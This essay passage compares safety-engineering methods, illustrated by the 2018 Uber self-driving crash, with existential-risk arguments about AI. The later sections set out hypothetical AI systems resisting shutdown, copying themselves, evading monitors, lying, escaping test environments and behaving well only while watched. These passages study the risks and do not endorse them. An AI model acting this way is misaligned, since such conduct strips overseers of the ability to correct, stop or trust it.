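On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes with an operator in the driver's seat. It approached Herzberg at 45 miles per hour, and its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist, but never predicted her path correctly.

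The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for its braking system to prevent it. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency if braking could only make a crash less severe, so it relied on the operator to respond. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for about five seconds. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

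The NTSB did not use STPA, but its findings are detailed enough to show how an analyst could have. The loss is the death or injury of anyone in or near the car. The hazard is that the car moves at speed while neither the software nor the operator is ready to brake for a person in its path. The adverse conditions were a pedestrian crossing at night, away from a crosswalk, with drugs in her blood that can impair judgement. The NTSB counted her crossing as a contributing factor, but an STPA analyst would assume from the start that some people cross where they should not, particularly where a brick feature in the central reservation looked like a footpath.

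The control structure extends well beyond the car:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback in March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| State of Arizona | Permit, restrict or stop testing | Little, because the state had no safety-focused approval process |
| Uber's managers | Set staffing, supervise operators, choose which safety features stay on | Video of the operators, which the company rarely reviewed |
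| Operator | Take over the steering and brakes | Her own view of the road, and a tablet display |
| Driving software | Steer, accelerate, brake | Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light |

For the third step, the analyst asks about every control action in four ways. Here is the software's decision to brake, with hypothetical examples:

| How braking can be unsafe | Example |
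|---|---|
| The software does not brake | It tracks an object in the road without slowing down |
| It brakes when it should not | It stops hard for a plastic bag, and the car behind runs into it |
| It brakes at the wrong time | It waits until a collision is unavoidable |
| It brakes for too short a time | It releases the brake while the person is still crossing |

An engineer who worries about the plastic bag may restrict emergency braking, which makes the car more likely to fail to stop for a person. This trade-off is harder to miss when all four rows are seen together. The analyst then repeats the analysis for the operator and the managers. A manager can also act too late, for example by checking the video of an inattentive operator only after a crash.

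The fourth step is to ask why. The software did not slow the car because it had no stable classification of Herzberg or prediction of her path. The Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking could have been a second layer of protection, but Uber had switched them off during self-driving without fully replacing them. The operator was alone because, less than five months earlier, Uber had cut its crews from two people to one, while General Motors' Cruise still used two (Fortune, 2019). Uber's self-driving unit also had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

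The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and inadequate safety culture contributed, as did Arizona's insufficient oversight. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and press coverage focused on her phone. Dobbe uses the case to illustrate another of Leveson's lessons, that the way to reduce operator error is to change the operator's working environment. After the crash, Uber and the city made changes that did not depend on one operator becoming more vigilant. Uber put a second person back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time and left the Volvo's emergency braking available. The city replaced the brick path with rocks.

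Hindsight makes this analysis much easier. Before the crash, it would have produced a long list of unsafe actions, most of which never killed anybody, and Uber's managers might have ignored the important ones. The method can clearly represent the causes of this death, but the case is no evidence that using it would have prevented the crash.

### Safety cases

After the crash, the NTSB recommended that the federal road safety regulator should require companies to submit safety assessments, which had been voluntary, and should evaluate them. It wanted Arizona to demand a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators before it granted a permit. Other hazardous industries have a more developed version of this idea. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A hypothetical one for the Tempe test might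 have looked like this:

- **Context:** one car drives a mapped 11.2-mile loop, by day and by night, with one trained operator.
- **Claim:** the car is acceptably safe to test in this context.
- **Argument:** the car will hit somebody only if the software and the operator both fail to brake. Each failure is rare, and neither makes the other more likely.
- **Evidence:** track tests of the software, reaction times of the operators, and video showing how often they look away.

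A reviewer can challenge any of these. She might notice that the argument depends on failures being independent, ask for the video, and find that the video contradicts it. If Uber moved the car to another city or installed new software, the claim would no longer cover what the company was doing.

The hardest fault to find in a safety case is a hazard that nobody thought of, because the omission leaves no visible gap in the argument. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, argues that developers cannot have high confidence in a safety case unless they looked for hazards systematically. Some researchers want AI companies to write safety cases for their most capable models, but the companies describe workshops and discussions with experts, and no systematic method for finding hazards. A safety case can also become mere paperwork, as the Nimrod Review (2009)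 warned after investigating the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft in Afghanistan. Mylius cites this warning and recommends that analysts keep their work tied to action.

Machine learning makes the safety argument harder because nobody writes down the rule by which a learned component decides. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is for building the part of a safety case that concerns such a component. Engineers first establish what the whole system needs from the component, then argue that the training data, the trained model, the tests and the installation each support that requirement. The requirement for a pedestrian detector would have to specify distance, lighting and delay, because "recognises people" would be too vague. Engineers would also need to check that the data included people pushing bicycles away from crossings.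 AMLAS covers only the learned component, so the wider safety case still has to address the risk of a distracted operator.

### Why testing is not enough

A company might prefer to skip the argument and drive until its record is convincing. For rare accidents this takes an impractical amount of driving. Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that its true rate is below r, the company must drive so far that a fleet with rate r would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

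e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r

American roads have roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show only that its cars' death rate is no higher than the average for human drivers, the company would need about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles.

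Strictly, the count of test miles must also restart with each new version of the software, because a change that fixes one fault may introduce another. The test miles must resemble the miles that customers will drive, too. Authorities had recorded no pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years on the stretch of road where Herzberg died, but humans had done almost all the driving there. The same arithmetic applies outside transport. To show that the triage tool causes fewer than one death per 100,000 patients, a hospital would need to use it on about 300,000 patients without the tool causing a death, and would need to know which deaths the tool had caused.

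Tests are still worth running because they can reveal danger much faster than they can establish safety. Companies can also count events that are more common than deaths, such as near misses, or simulate billions of miles of driving. But then they need evidence that near misses predict deaths, or that the simulator resembles a real road.

Dobbe, following Leveson, goes further and argues that training a model to make fewer errors can lower the probability of a disaster but not eliminate it, so engineers should expect the model to fail and examine the safeguards around it. This is sensible advice, but safeguards also fail at some rate. The safeguard in Uber's self-driving test car, for example, was a human operator who was distracted by a phone. Even if engineers give up on calculating the overall probability of a disaster, they still need a way to tell good safeguards from poor ones.

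### Applying the methods to AI

Developers of AI products do not usually work this way. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who manage or study the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewees found existing practice disorganised. Companies rewarded teams for launching products, and it was sometimes unclear who was responsible for checking a dataset. The interviewees welcomed the structure of FMEA and STPA, and particularly liked that STPA begins with the people who could be harmed. Some doubted that their employers would adopt either method without changing what they reward, and many asked how to analyse a language model with no defined use.

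These were first impressions. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and discussed it for another ten. The study is reasonable evidence about obstacles inside companies, but it provides little evidence on whether the methods find harms that companies currently miss, because nobody in it carried out a full analysis.

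Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, did carry out full analyses, of three very different systems:

- a simple statistical model, under development in the Netherlands, to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies;
- an insulin pump, under development in Canada, that adjusts each patient's dose by learning from the results;
- image generators that artists use to make storyboards for videos.

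STPA's four steps carried over with some changes. A component's place in the control structure can change with how it is used. The sepsis warning is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the warning system controls the doctors. An audit of the model alone could find its accuracy and fairness acceptable even while doctors were misdiagnosing babies because they trusted or misread the alerts. The three researchers also added a type of loss scenario that conventional STPA does not usually cover, in which retraining or wider use gives a system new abilities faster than its safeguards change.

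Image generators have the open-ended uses that worried the interviewees. The researchers dealt with this by analysing only one use, making and publishing a storyboard. This works, but it leaves every other use unexamined. They also concede that the results depend on the analysts' values, and recommend that several different analysts repeat the work. They did not measure whether their analyses led to safer products.

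Mylius applied STPA to a more capable system, a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might send confidential code outside it. He examined four unsafe control actions in detail, including a shutdown that staff order too late and a human check that wrongly passes a malicious result. He concluded that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. However, he studied only one threat in an imagined company and had no separate analysis by another method for comparison.

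Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reconstructed a generic AI company from public documents and asked how its staff could lose the ability to restrain, check, reverse or stop changes made by AI. They did not use fault trees, because control can erode gradually without a single triggering event. They also could not estimate probabilities, because there has been no catastrophic loss of control to calculate them from. They found that monitoring could be too slow for a stop order to arrive in time, and that published policies name someone who may expand a system's use but nobody who may reduce it.

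Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a company's records, so they could not confirm that these hazards occur in practice or rank them by importance. One of the two methods they used alongside STPA assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls. That assumption fits most factories and hospitals, but it excludes an AI system that tries to evade its monitors, one of the cases that most concerns existential-risk researchers.

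*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and reserved mainly for severe losses such as death. Mylius responds by citing a pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an online service. Google estimated that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging about the labour required, but the estimate is Google's own and concerns the reliability of a service.

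Mylius expects language models to take over some of the work. Carlucci and colleagues have already used them to suggest loss scenarios, but warn that this could skew which scenarios the analysts considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted safety tool and finds hazards in the tool itself. For example, someone could tamper with a system's description to steer the analysis away from the system's dangers.

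### Whether injustice can be a loss to control

An engineer who accepts the sociologists' findings could add injustice to the list of losses in STPA. *E-LENS* (2025), which describes a method for assuring the ethics of AI systems, gives loss of fairness as an example, and the three case studies by Rismani and colleagues include losses of privacy, autonomy and diversity as well as injury and death.

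Dobbe makes the fullest case for analysing software and the people who use it as one system. Many researchers have tried to make predictive policing fair by correcting the model's output. But if police already make too many arrests in some neighbourhoods, officers using the corrected model may continue to do so, and their arrests become the data for the next version. An analyst who includes the police force in the system can treat this cycle as a hazard.

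His other example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly on the basis of a risk classification system. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. The authorities had no adequate model of what a false accusation does to a family. Dobbe argues that with one, they could have derived safety constraints, such as a proper way to contest the accusation.

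This is persuasive when nearly everyone agrees afterwards that the outcome was unacceptable, but often people disagree. Engineers can usually take for granted that a plane should not crash, whereas a court has to choose between definitions of fairness. Chouldechova showed that a risk score usually cannot satisfy all of them when the groups' recorded rates differ, so an analyst who wrote them all as constraints would be specifying a tool that nobody could build. STPA could expose this conflict early, but people would still have to decide which constraint to drop.

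Some objections are to a system's purpose. The interview study acknowledges that neither FMEA nor STPA can answer whether a technology is good for society. If software guesses people's gender from their faces, an analyst might make it slightly safer without addressing the objection that no machine should be guessing gender. One ethicist in the study also warned that modelling a society as controllers and feedback means choosing proxies for social phenomena, which will be insufficient. This is close to the formalism trap that Selbst and colleagues described.

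The two strands also tend to start from different people's interests. A safety case supports the claim that a system is "acceptably" safe, so somebody has to decide what is acceptable. In Mylius's example, all six losses belong to the AI company: its intellectual property, productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and ability to operate. He notes that a full analysis might add other people's losses, such as harm to national security. In Tempe, Uber in effect decided how much danger pedestrians would face, and Arizona had no process requiring the company to justify that decision. A sociologist would probably start with the people who had no part in making it.

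Learning from accidents can conflict with holding people responsible for them. Leveson calls blame "the enemy of safety", because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law keeps its accident reports out of civil claims for damages. That helps investigators learn what happened, but a family accused of fraud may want compensation and an official who has to answer for the decision. Dobbe replies that an organisation can protect people who report problems and still make clear who is responsible for what. He follows the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who recommends deciding in advance how an organisation will judge risky acts, who will judge them, and how people can appeal.

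Dobbe's main argument for joining the two strands is that each needs the other by its own standards. If safety comes from the whole system, an engineer who leaves out police practices or a family's right to appeal has not finished the safety analysis. Sociologists gain a way to turn a criticism of an institution into a requirement that a particular person must meet. Dobbe admits that the methods can also entrench existing power, since the analyst decides who counts as a controller and whose losses go on the list. He therefore wants vulnerable people to take part when engineers design a system and its safeguards. That gives them a say over which losses are included, but someone still has to set the acceptable level of risk. Families who had been through the Dutch scandal would probably demand much stronger evidence before an accusation than the officials who accused them would.

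## The case made by existential-risk researchers

Existential-risk researchers worry about AI systems that would try to stop engineers from examining them or switching them off. Safety engineers mostly study systems that fail passively. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian, for example, but it did nothing to resist being examined or switched off. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts AI with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but a highly capable AI system with the wrong objective might also try to spread and outthink the people containing it, which contamination can't do.

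Joseph Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on existential risk. He breaks the argument into six premises and asks whether all six will come true by 2070. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) later matched its own claims to these premises.

### The six premises

Carlsmith first argues that it is possible to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to work out what they would gain from having power over people. He thinks they are possible because the human brain is nowhere near a hard limit on intelligence. It has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer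 can fill a warehouse. This is a good reason to think that somebody could eventually build such a system, but it doesn't help predict when.

People would also have strong incentives to build them. Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines and plan election campaigns. They work for rewards but might seize power if they got the chance. During a pandemic or a close Senate race, somebody would take the risk of using them, and rivals who refused would fall behind. The main doubt is whether useful systems need to be planners, since a company might get the same work from a collection of specialised tools that don't plan.

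The third premise concerns the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, illustrate it with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness also had a misspecified objective. With current methods, choosing a better objective may not be enough, because developers select systems for how they behave on some measure and don't directly control or understand the objectives those systems end up with. For this premise, Carlsmith asks whether it will be much harder to build a system that won't seek power in the situations it meets than to build one that will seek power but looks good enough to release.

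The argument that a wrong objective would be very dangerous also depends on a claim that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence: almost any objective gives a system reasons to keep running, protect its goals and acquire resources. A system that is supposed to cure a disease can't finish if somebody switches it off, and it will probably get further with more money and computers. It therefore has a reason to resist being switched off, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike people. This reasoning works best for systems with long-term aims. A system whose only aim is to complete its current answer has little reason to acquire resources. Carlsmith also thinks that developers might make a lot of progress by training hard against any power-seeking they can observe.

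The fourth premise is that some of these systems seek power after release and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The fifth is that people fail to correct them, and the damage grows until humanity has permanently lost control. If a laboratory notices a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, it can easily shut the system down, but a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to remove.

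But a system that seeks power might not get it. It would face banks, governments and security teams with AI of their own, and it might have to wait for laboratory experiments or for somebody to build a chip factory. It could outperform every individual human at some task and still lose to a large organisation.

The last premise is that such a loss of control would be an existential catastrophe. Andrew Critch and David Krueger use the word "prepotent" for AI that changes the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that humanity cannot stop, according to a summary of their *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. Some people doubt that losing control would turn out badly. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Carlsmith, however, sees no reason to expect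 intelligence to produce good values. If programmers build a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, not lead it to conclude that it should win. He does not claim that humans have a right to rule over machines forever. He thinks sharing power with AI may turn out to be right, but that people should choose it knowingly.

### The 5% estimate

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true, then multiplied them:

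| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 5.4% |
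| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He published this in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note that raised the total to more than 10%, without new figures for the separate premises. Fairly small changes can produce such an increase, since raising both 40% figures to 60% gives 11.6%. The feasibility figure is probably the most outdated, because it forecast AI progress before ChatGPT existed. A reader who is now certain of that premise and keeps the other numbers gets about 8%.

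The multiplication works only if a forecaster estimates each probability assuming that the earlier premises are true, which is hard to do. To judge whether people would fail to correct the systems, she has to imagine a world in which AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's reasons to prevent it. If she pictures today's world instead, she will probably be too optimistic.

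The number of steps also matters. If a forecaster is reluctant to go above 90% for anything, ten premises she thinks nearly certain will multiply to only 35%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's most pessimistic writers, calls this problem the "multiple stage fallacy". Multiplying many steps can also exaggerate the danger. If survival requires six things to go right and each has a 65% chance, the chance of survival is less than 8%. Carlsmith replies that an argument with fewer premises may just hide how many things have to be true. He wrote shorter and more positively worded versions of his own argument, but they are a weak check because he tried to make their probabilities agree with the original ones.

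His figure excludes catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, and he would add a percentage point or two for some of those. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also says he discusses the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who are unusually worried about it. The individual numbers are more useful than the total, because a critic can use them to show which premise she rejects.

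### Why waiting for accidents may not be enough

Existential-risk researchers think the worst failure of an advanced AI system might leave no survivors able to learn from it and change the system, so people would have to prevent it the first time. Transport, by contrast, has become safer partly because people learned from accidents. Uber and the city of Tempe, for example, both made changes after Elaine Herzberg's death.

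Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, calculates how demanding this could be. Suppose that people carry out a million risky operations, such as handing an important decision to an AI system or letting one AI system upgrade another. If p is the chance that a single operation is safe, being just 55% confident that all of them are safe requires:

p^1,000,000 = 0.55, so p ≈ 0.9999994

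That allows about six catastrophes in ten million operations. Demonstrating such a low rate with 95% confidence would take about five million operations without a catastrophe, by the same arithmetic that applies to test miles for self-driving cars. This is five times as many operations as people wanted to carry out. The calculation assumes that the operations are independent. If they all depend on the same model, they will tend to be safe together or fail together, and the requirement is less strict, but a single fault could affect all of them.

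Carlsmith expects smaller failures, which he calls warning shots, to come first. His examples include an AI system that lies to people, breaks out of a test environment or gains access to resources without permission. He would like them to happen early, while systems are weak and there is time to respond. Ben Garfinkel, whom he quotes, argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and will presumably stop building systems that keep failing.

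Carlsmith thinks it would be too optimistic to rely on warning shots. Developers may correct the behaviour without correcting the objective behind it. For example, penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people would notice, so warning shots could become rarer while the underlying problem stays the same. Even a clear warning may not stop everyone. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but governments still have not solved climate change.

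Carlsmith accepts that there are also encouraging precedents. Nuclear accidents helped turn countries such as the United States away from nuclear power, and scientists have held back from cloning humans. His estimates imply a 60% chance that people would avoid permanently losing control even after a trillion dollars of damage.

Much of this disagreement is about concealment. People who drive a car with faulty brakes for long enough will discover the fault. But if an AI system behaves well because it expects people to catch any misbehaviour, a long record of good behaviour is poor evidence of what it will do when it no longer expects that.

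### Testing systems before release

People who want to prevent an accident need evidence of the danger before it happens. A system's abilities are easier to measure than its objectives, and they limit how much harm it could do. A model that can't break into a computer network can't escape through one, whatever its objective. Researchers therefore test models before release to see whether they can find and exploit security holes, help somebody make a biological weapon, or copy themselves to another machine. If a model can't do a task in testing, that is only moderately reassuring, because the tester may not have found the best way to draw out the ability.

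Other researchers study deceptive or unsanctioned behaviour. They might give a model a task that it can complete only by cheating, then check whether it cheats and whether it admits this. The situations are often contrived, so a bad result shows that the behaviour is possible but not how often it will occur in normal use. Good results can mislead too, because a system that recognises a test can behave well for as long as the test lasts. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* treats situational awareness as a precondition of the danger, meaning that a system knows it is an AI system and whether it is in training or in use. Carlsmith compares the problem with catching lies. Parents can usually tell when a small child is lying, but this doesn't make them good at catching an adult much cleverer than they are.

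Researchers also measure the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024. One of them, Richard Ngo, said that the models of the time could solve a five-minute maths puzzle but were nowhere near able to write a maths textbook. By 2026 the best systems could complete some software tasks that take skilled people many hours. Task length matters to the argument because taking power would probably require a long series of steps. However, software tasks with a clear right answer may be a poor guide to how a system would cope with banks, factories and human opponents.

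None of these tests covers the organisation that has to act on the results, which Carlucci and colleagues studied in their 2026 hazard analysis. Some of McLean's interviewees also placed their hopes in interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. If it succeeded, developers would no longer have to infer a system's objectives from behaviour that the system might be faking.

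### Disagreements among existential-risk researchers

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2025 that if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like current methods, everyone will almost certainly die. Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% is much lower, though it would be intolerable in any other industry. These positions can lead to very different advice. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain has little reason to let companies continue while researchers improve their tests, whereas someone who puts the risk at 10% may think better tests and careful companies could make a large difference.

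McLean found more disagreement than he had expected. Seven interviewees accepted, to some degree, the scenario in which a misaligned system takes over, and two rejected it. Some of the others emphasised misuse, or social dangers such as extreme inequality and institutional collapse. Four thought progress would likely become extremely fast once AI systems could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. Krueger found it highly plausible that the world could go from seeming normal to having superhuman systems out of control in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to human-level AI and beyond to take several months to a couple of years.

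The argument doesn't have to assume a sudden takeover. The version that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct includes an "intelligence explosion", in which a system repeatedly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. Carlsmith doesn't assume one. He thinks rapid progress would make correction harder, but that humanity could also lose control to many competing systems without any one of them ever ruling the world.

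McLean's counts can't show what most researchers in the field believe, because he chose interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, not all of them discussed every topic, and all of them already took existential risk somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised it. They also criticised the field as a whole for relying too heavily on theory, keeping to itself and neglecting policy. Some said the field had encouraged a race between the leading AI companies by supporting them, a complaint its outside critics also make.

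### Critch's ratings of responsible AI research

In a 2020 post, Critch, whose main concern is existential risk, assessed responsible AI research in detail. He scored ten areas of AI research from 0 to 10 for how much new work in each would help prevent an existential catastrophe. He separately scored how much a person worried about existential risk would learn from working in each area.

| Research area | What it studies | Helpfulness | Educational value |
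|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for what AI systems do | 8 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Making a system's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 |
| Computational social choice | Using algorithms to make group decisions | 7 | 7 |
| Fairness | Making systems' decisions fair by some definition | 6 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 7 |
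| Side-effect minimisation | Keeping systems from causing damage as they pursue a goal | 4 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | The mathematics of agents and decisions | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI systems that interact | 2 | 6 |
| Robustness to new conditions | Reliability when the world differs from the training data | 1 | 4 |
| Preference learning | Working out what people want from what they do or say | 1 | 4 |

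The ranking does not favour alignment, existential-risk researchers' term for the technical problem of getting AI to do what its user wants, although some readers might expect it to. Critch gives low scores to areas where companies already have a commercial reason to make progress. Companies need products that work reliably and appeal to customers, so he expects research on robustness and preferences mainly to bring release dates forward, leaving governments less time to agree on rules. He thinks most alignment research has the same effect, and he apologised for saying so on a forum devoted to alignment.

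One reply to Critch is that a developer with better control over what a system is trying to do is less likely to release one that does something nobody wanted, which would make Carlsmith's third premise less probable. Critch has to assume that companies will use nearly all of the improvement to release products sooner, and he gives no data on whether they do.

He values fairness research because it makes computer scientists think about values that serve a whole society, and about the social setting of what they build. He also thinks it tends to work against the concentration of power, which could be dangerous if a small group controlled very capable AI. A third reason is that he considers it unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say. He counts the paper by Selbst and colleagues on abstraction traps, which is about courts and hiring rather than extinction, among the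 fairness papers most valuable for existential safety.

Critch also argues that technical research can make AI easier to regulate. A company can resist a public demand by claiming that nobody knows how to meet it. If researchers have already published a method, that excuse is less convincing, and a legislature can more easily turn the demand into law. Work on fair lending or explainable decisions could therefore help establish that governments may set requirements for AI, including later ones about catastrophic risk. This is plausible, but a law can also be badly designed or protect established companies from competitors, so the benefit depends on which demands researchers help satisfy.

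Critch bases his case for accountability on a comparison with drug companies. A company that wants to develop synthetic viruses needs authorisation, must follow standard safety procedures and must let outsiders check that it does. When Critch was writing, a technology company could develop almost any algorithm in private under rules it set for itself. He gave accountability a low educational score only because so little technical work on it existed.

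The scores are one researcher's subjective judgements, made in 2020, of how much each field contributes to preventing extinction. Critch acknowledges that most fairness research has not had that purpose. A researcher trying to stop a hospital from giving Black patients less care might welcome the 6 out of 10, but she would still want the work to be valued for its effect on those patients.

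## What counts as evidence for a harm that has not happened

Obermeyer and colleagues could show that a hospital's software disadvantaged Black patients because they had the patients' scores, diagnoses and bills. Nobody has records like these for a permanent loss of human control over the future, so existential-risk researchers must rely on other evidence, which many of their critics think is too weak to act on.

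Sociologists usually want a documented harm, with identifiable people and records that connect their loss to the system. Researchers can meet this standard only after a system has hurt somebody. Safety engineers act earlier, once an analyst can trace a credible path from a hazard to a loss, even though most such paths never lead to an accident.

Existential-risk researchers combine three kinds of evidence: an argument about what very capable systems would do, forecasts by people who know the technology, and laboratory experiments in which current models misbehave. These support each other less than they seem to, because some of the forecasters have heard the argument and the experimenters look for the behaviour it predicts.

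### Two surveys of AI researchers

In summer 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) ran the survey behind *Visions, values, voices* (2025). More than 4,000 AI researchers took part, which O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, believe is the largest number for any such survey. One question was "What worries you most about AI?", and respondents could write whatever they liked. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports how the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. These are some of the topics:

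| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

An answer could fall under several topics, so the last two together account for at most 7.4% of answers. Karanam calls the results a corrective to media hype about extinction.

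AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, asks them to estimate probabilities. In 2023 it got replies from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those it reached. It randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions were how likely future AI advances were to cause this, how likely they were to cause it within 100 years, and how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause it. The median answer was 5% for each of the first two and 10% for the third.

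The group ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, the median answer to the general question had risen to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

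Both surveys can be right. Suppose a researcher thinks that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction and that it will almost certainly flood the next election with fake videos. She may well say the videos worry her most, because she expects them soon and has already seen some. UCL would count her under misinformation, and AI Impacts would count her among the half who gave 10% or more.

AI Impacts' own respondents answered similarly. They also rated their concern about various scenarios over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, but only 46% had that much concern about powerful AI with badly set goals. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes a similar pattern in a small poll of 103 researchers in October 2026. More than 40% put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century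 at 10% or higher, but malicious use was the danger respondents most often put first, at 38%.

A risk can rank higher as a concern than it does for severity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth out of 24 risks when experts chose their top three concerns, but twentieth for severity. Part of the gap may arise because all the experts chose top concerns, while only specialists in each risk rated its severity.

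UCL did not ask AI researchers how likely they consider extinction, so people are wrong to quote its survey as evidence that researchers consider it unlikely. By the same reasoning, the 4.5% for bias would show that researchers see little danger of discrimination. People who quote the AI Impacts survey to show that researchers are preoccupied with extinction make the opposite mistake. That survey is better evidence that many AI researchers with no connection to existential-risk research do not dismiss the possibility of extinction. It can't establish that the true probability is 10%.

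### Objections to the AI Impacts survey

Some researchers think AI Impacts' survey questions lead respondents towards alarming answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, who read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He said many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that for some, respondents had to assume somebody would eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey never specified how AI was supposed to cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face criticised the choice of conferences for leaving out FAccT and AIES, the main ones for AI ethics.

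Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies to many of these criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, which means few people could have signed up because they were worried about extinction. Half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Grace also checked the respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median estimate was also 5%.

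That last result is good evidence that the figure did not come from worried volunteers, but if people who have hardly considered the question give the same median as everyone else, their answers may not reflect much knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey, found that many AI experts had limited exposure to basic AI safety concepts. Grace reports that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, though they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

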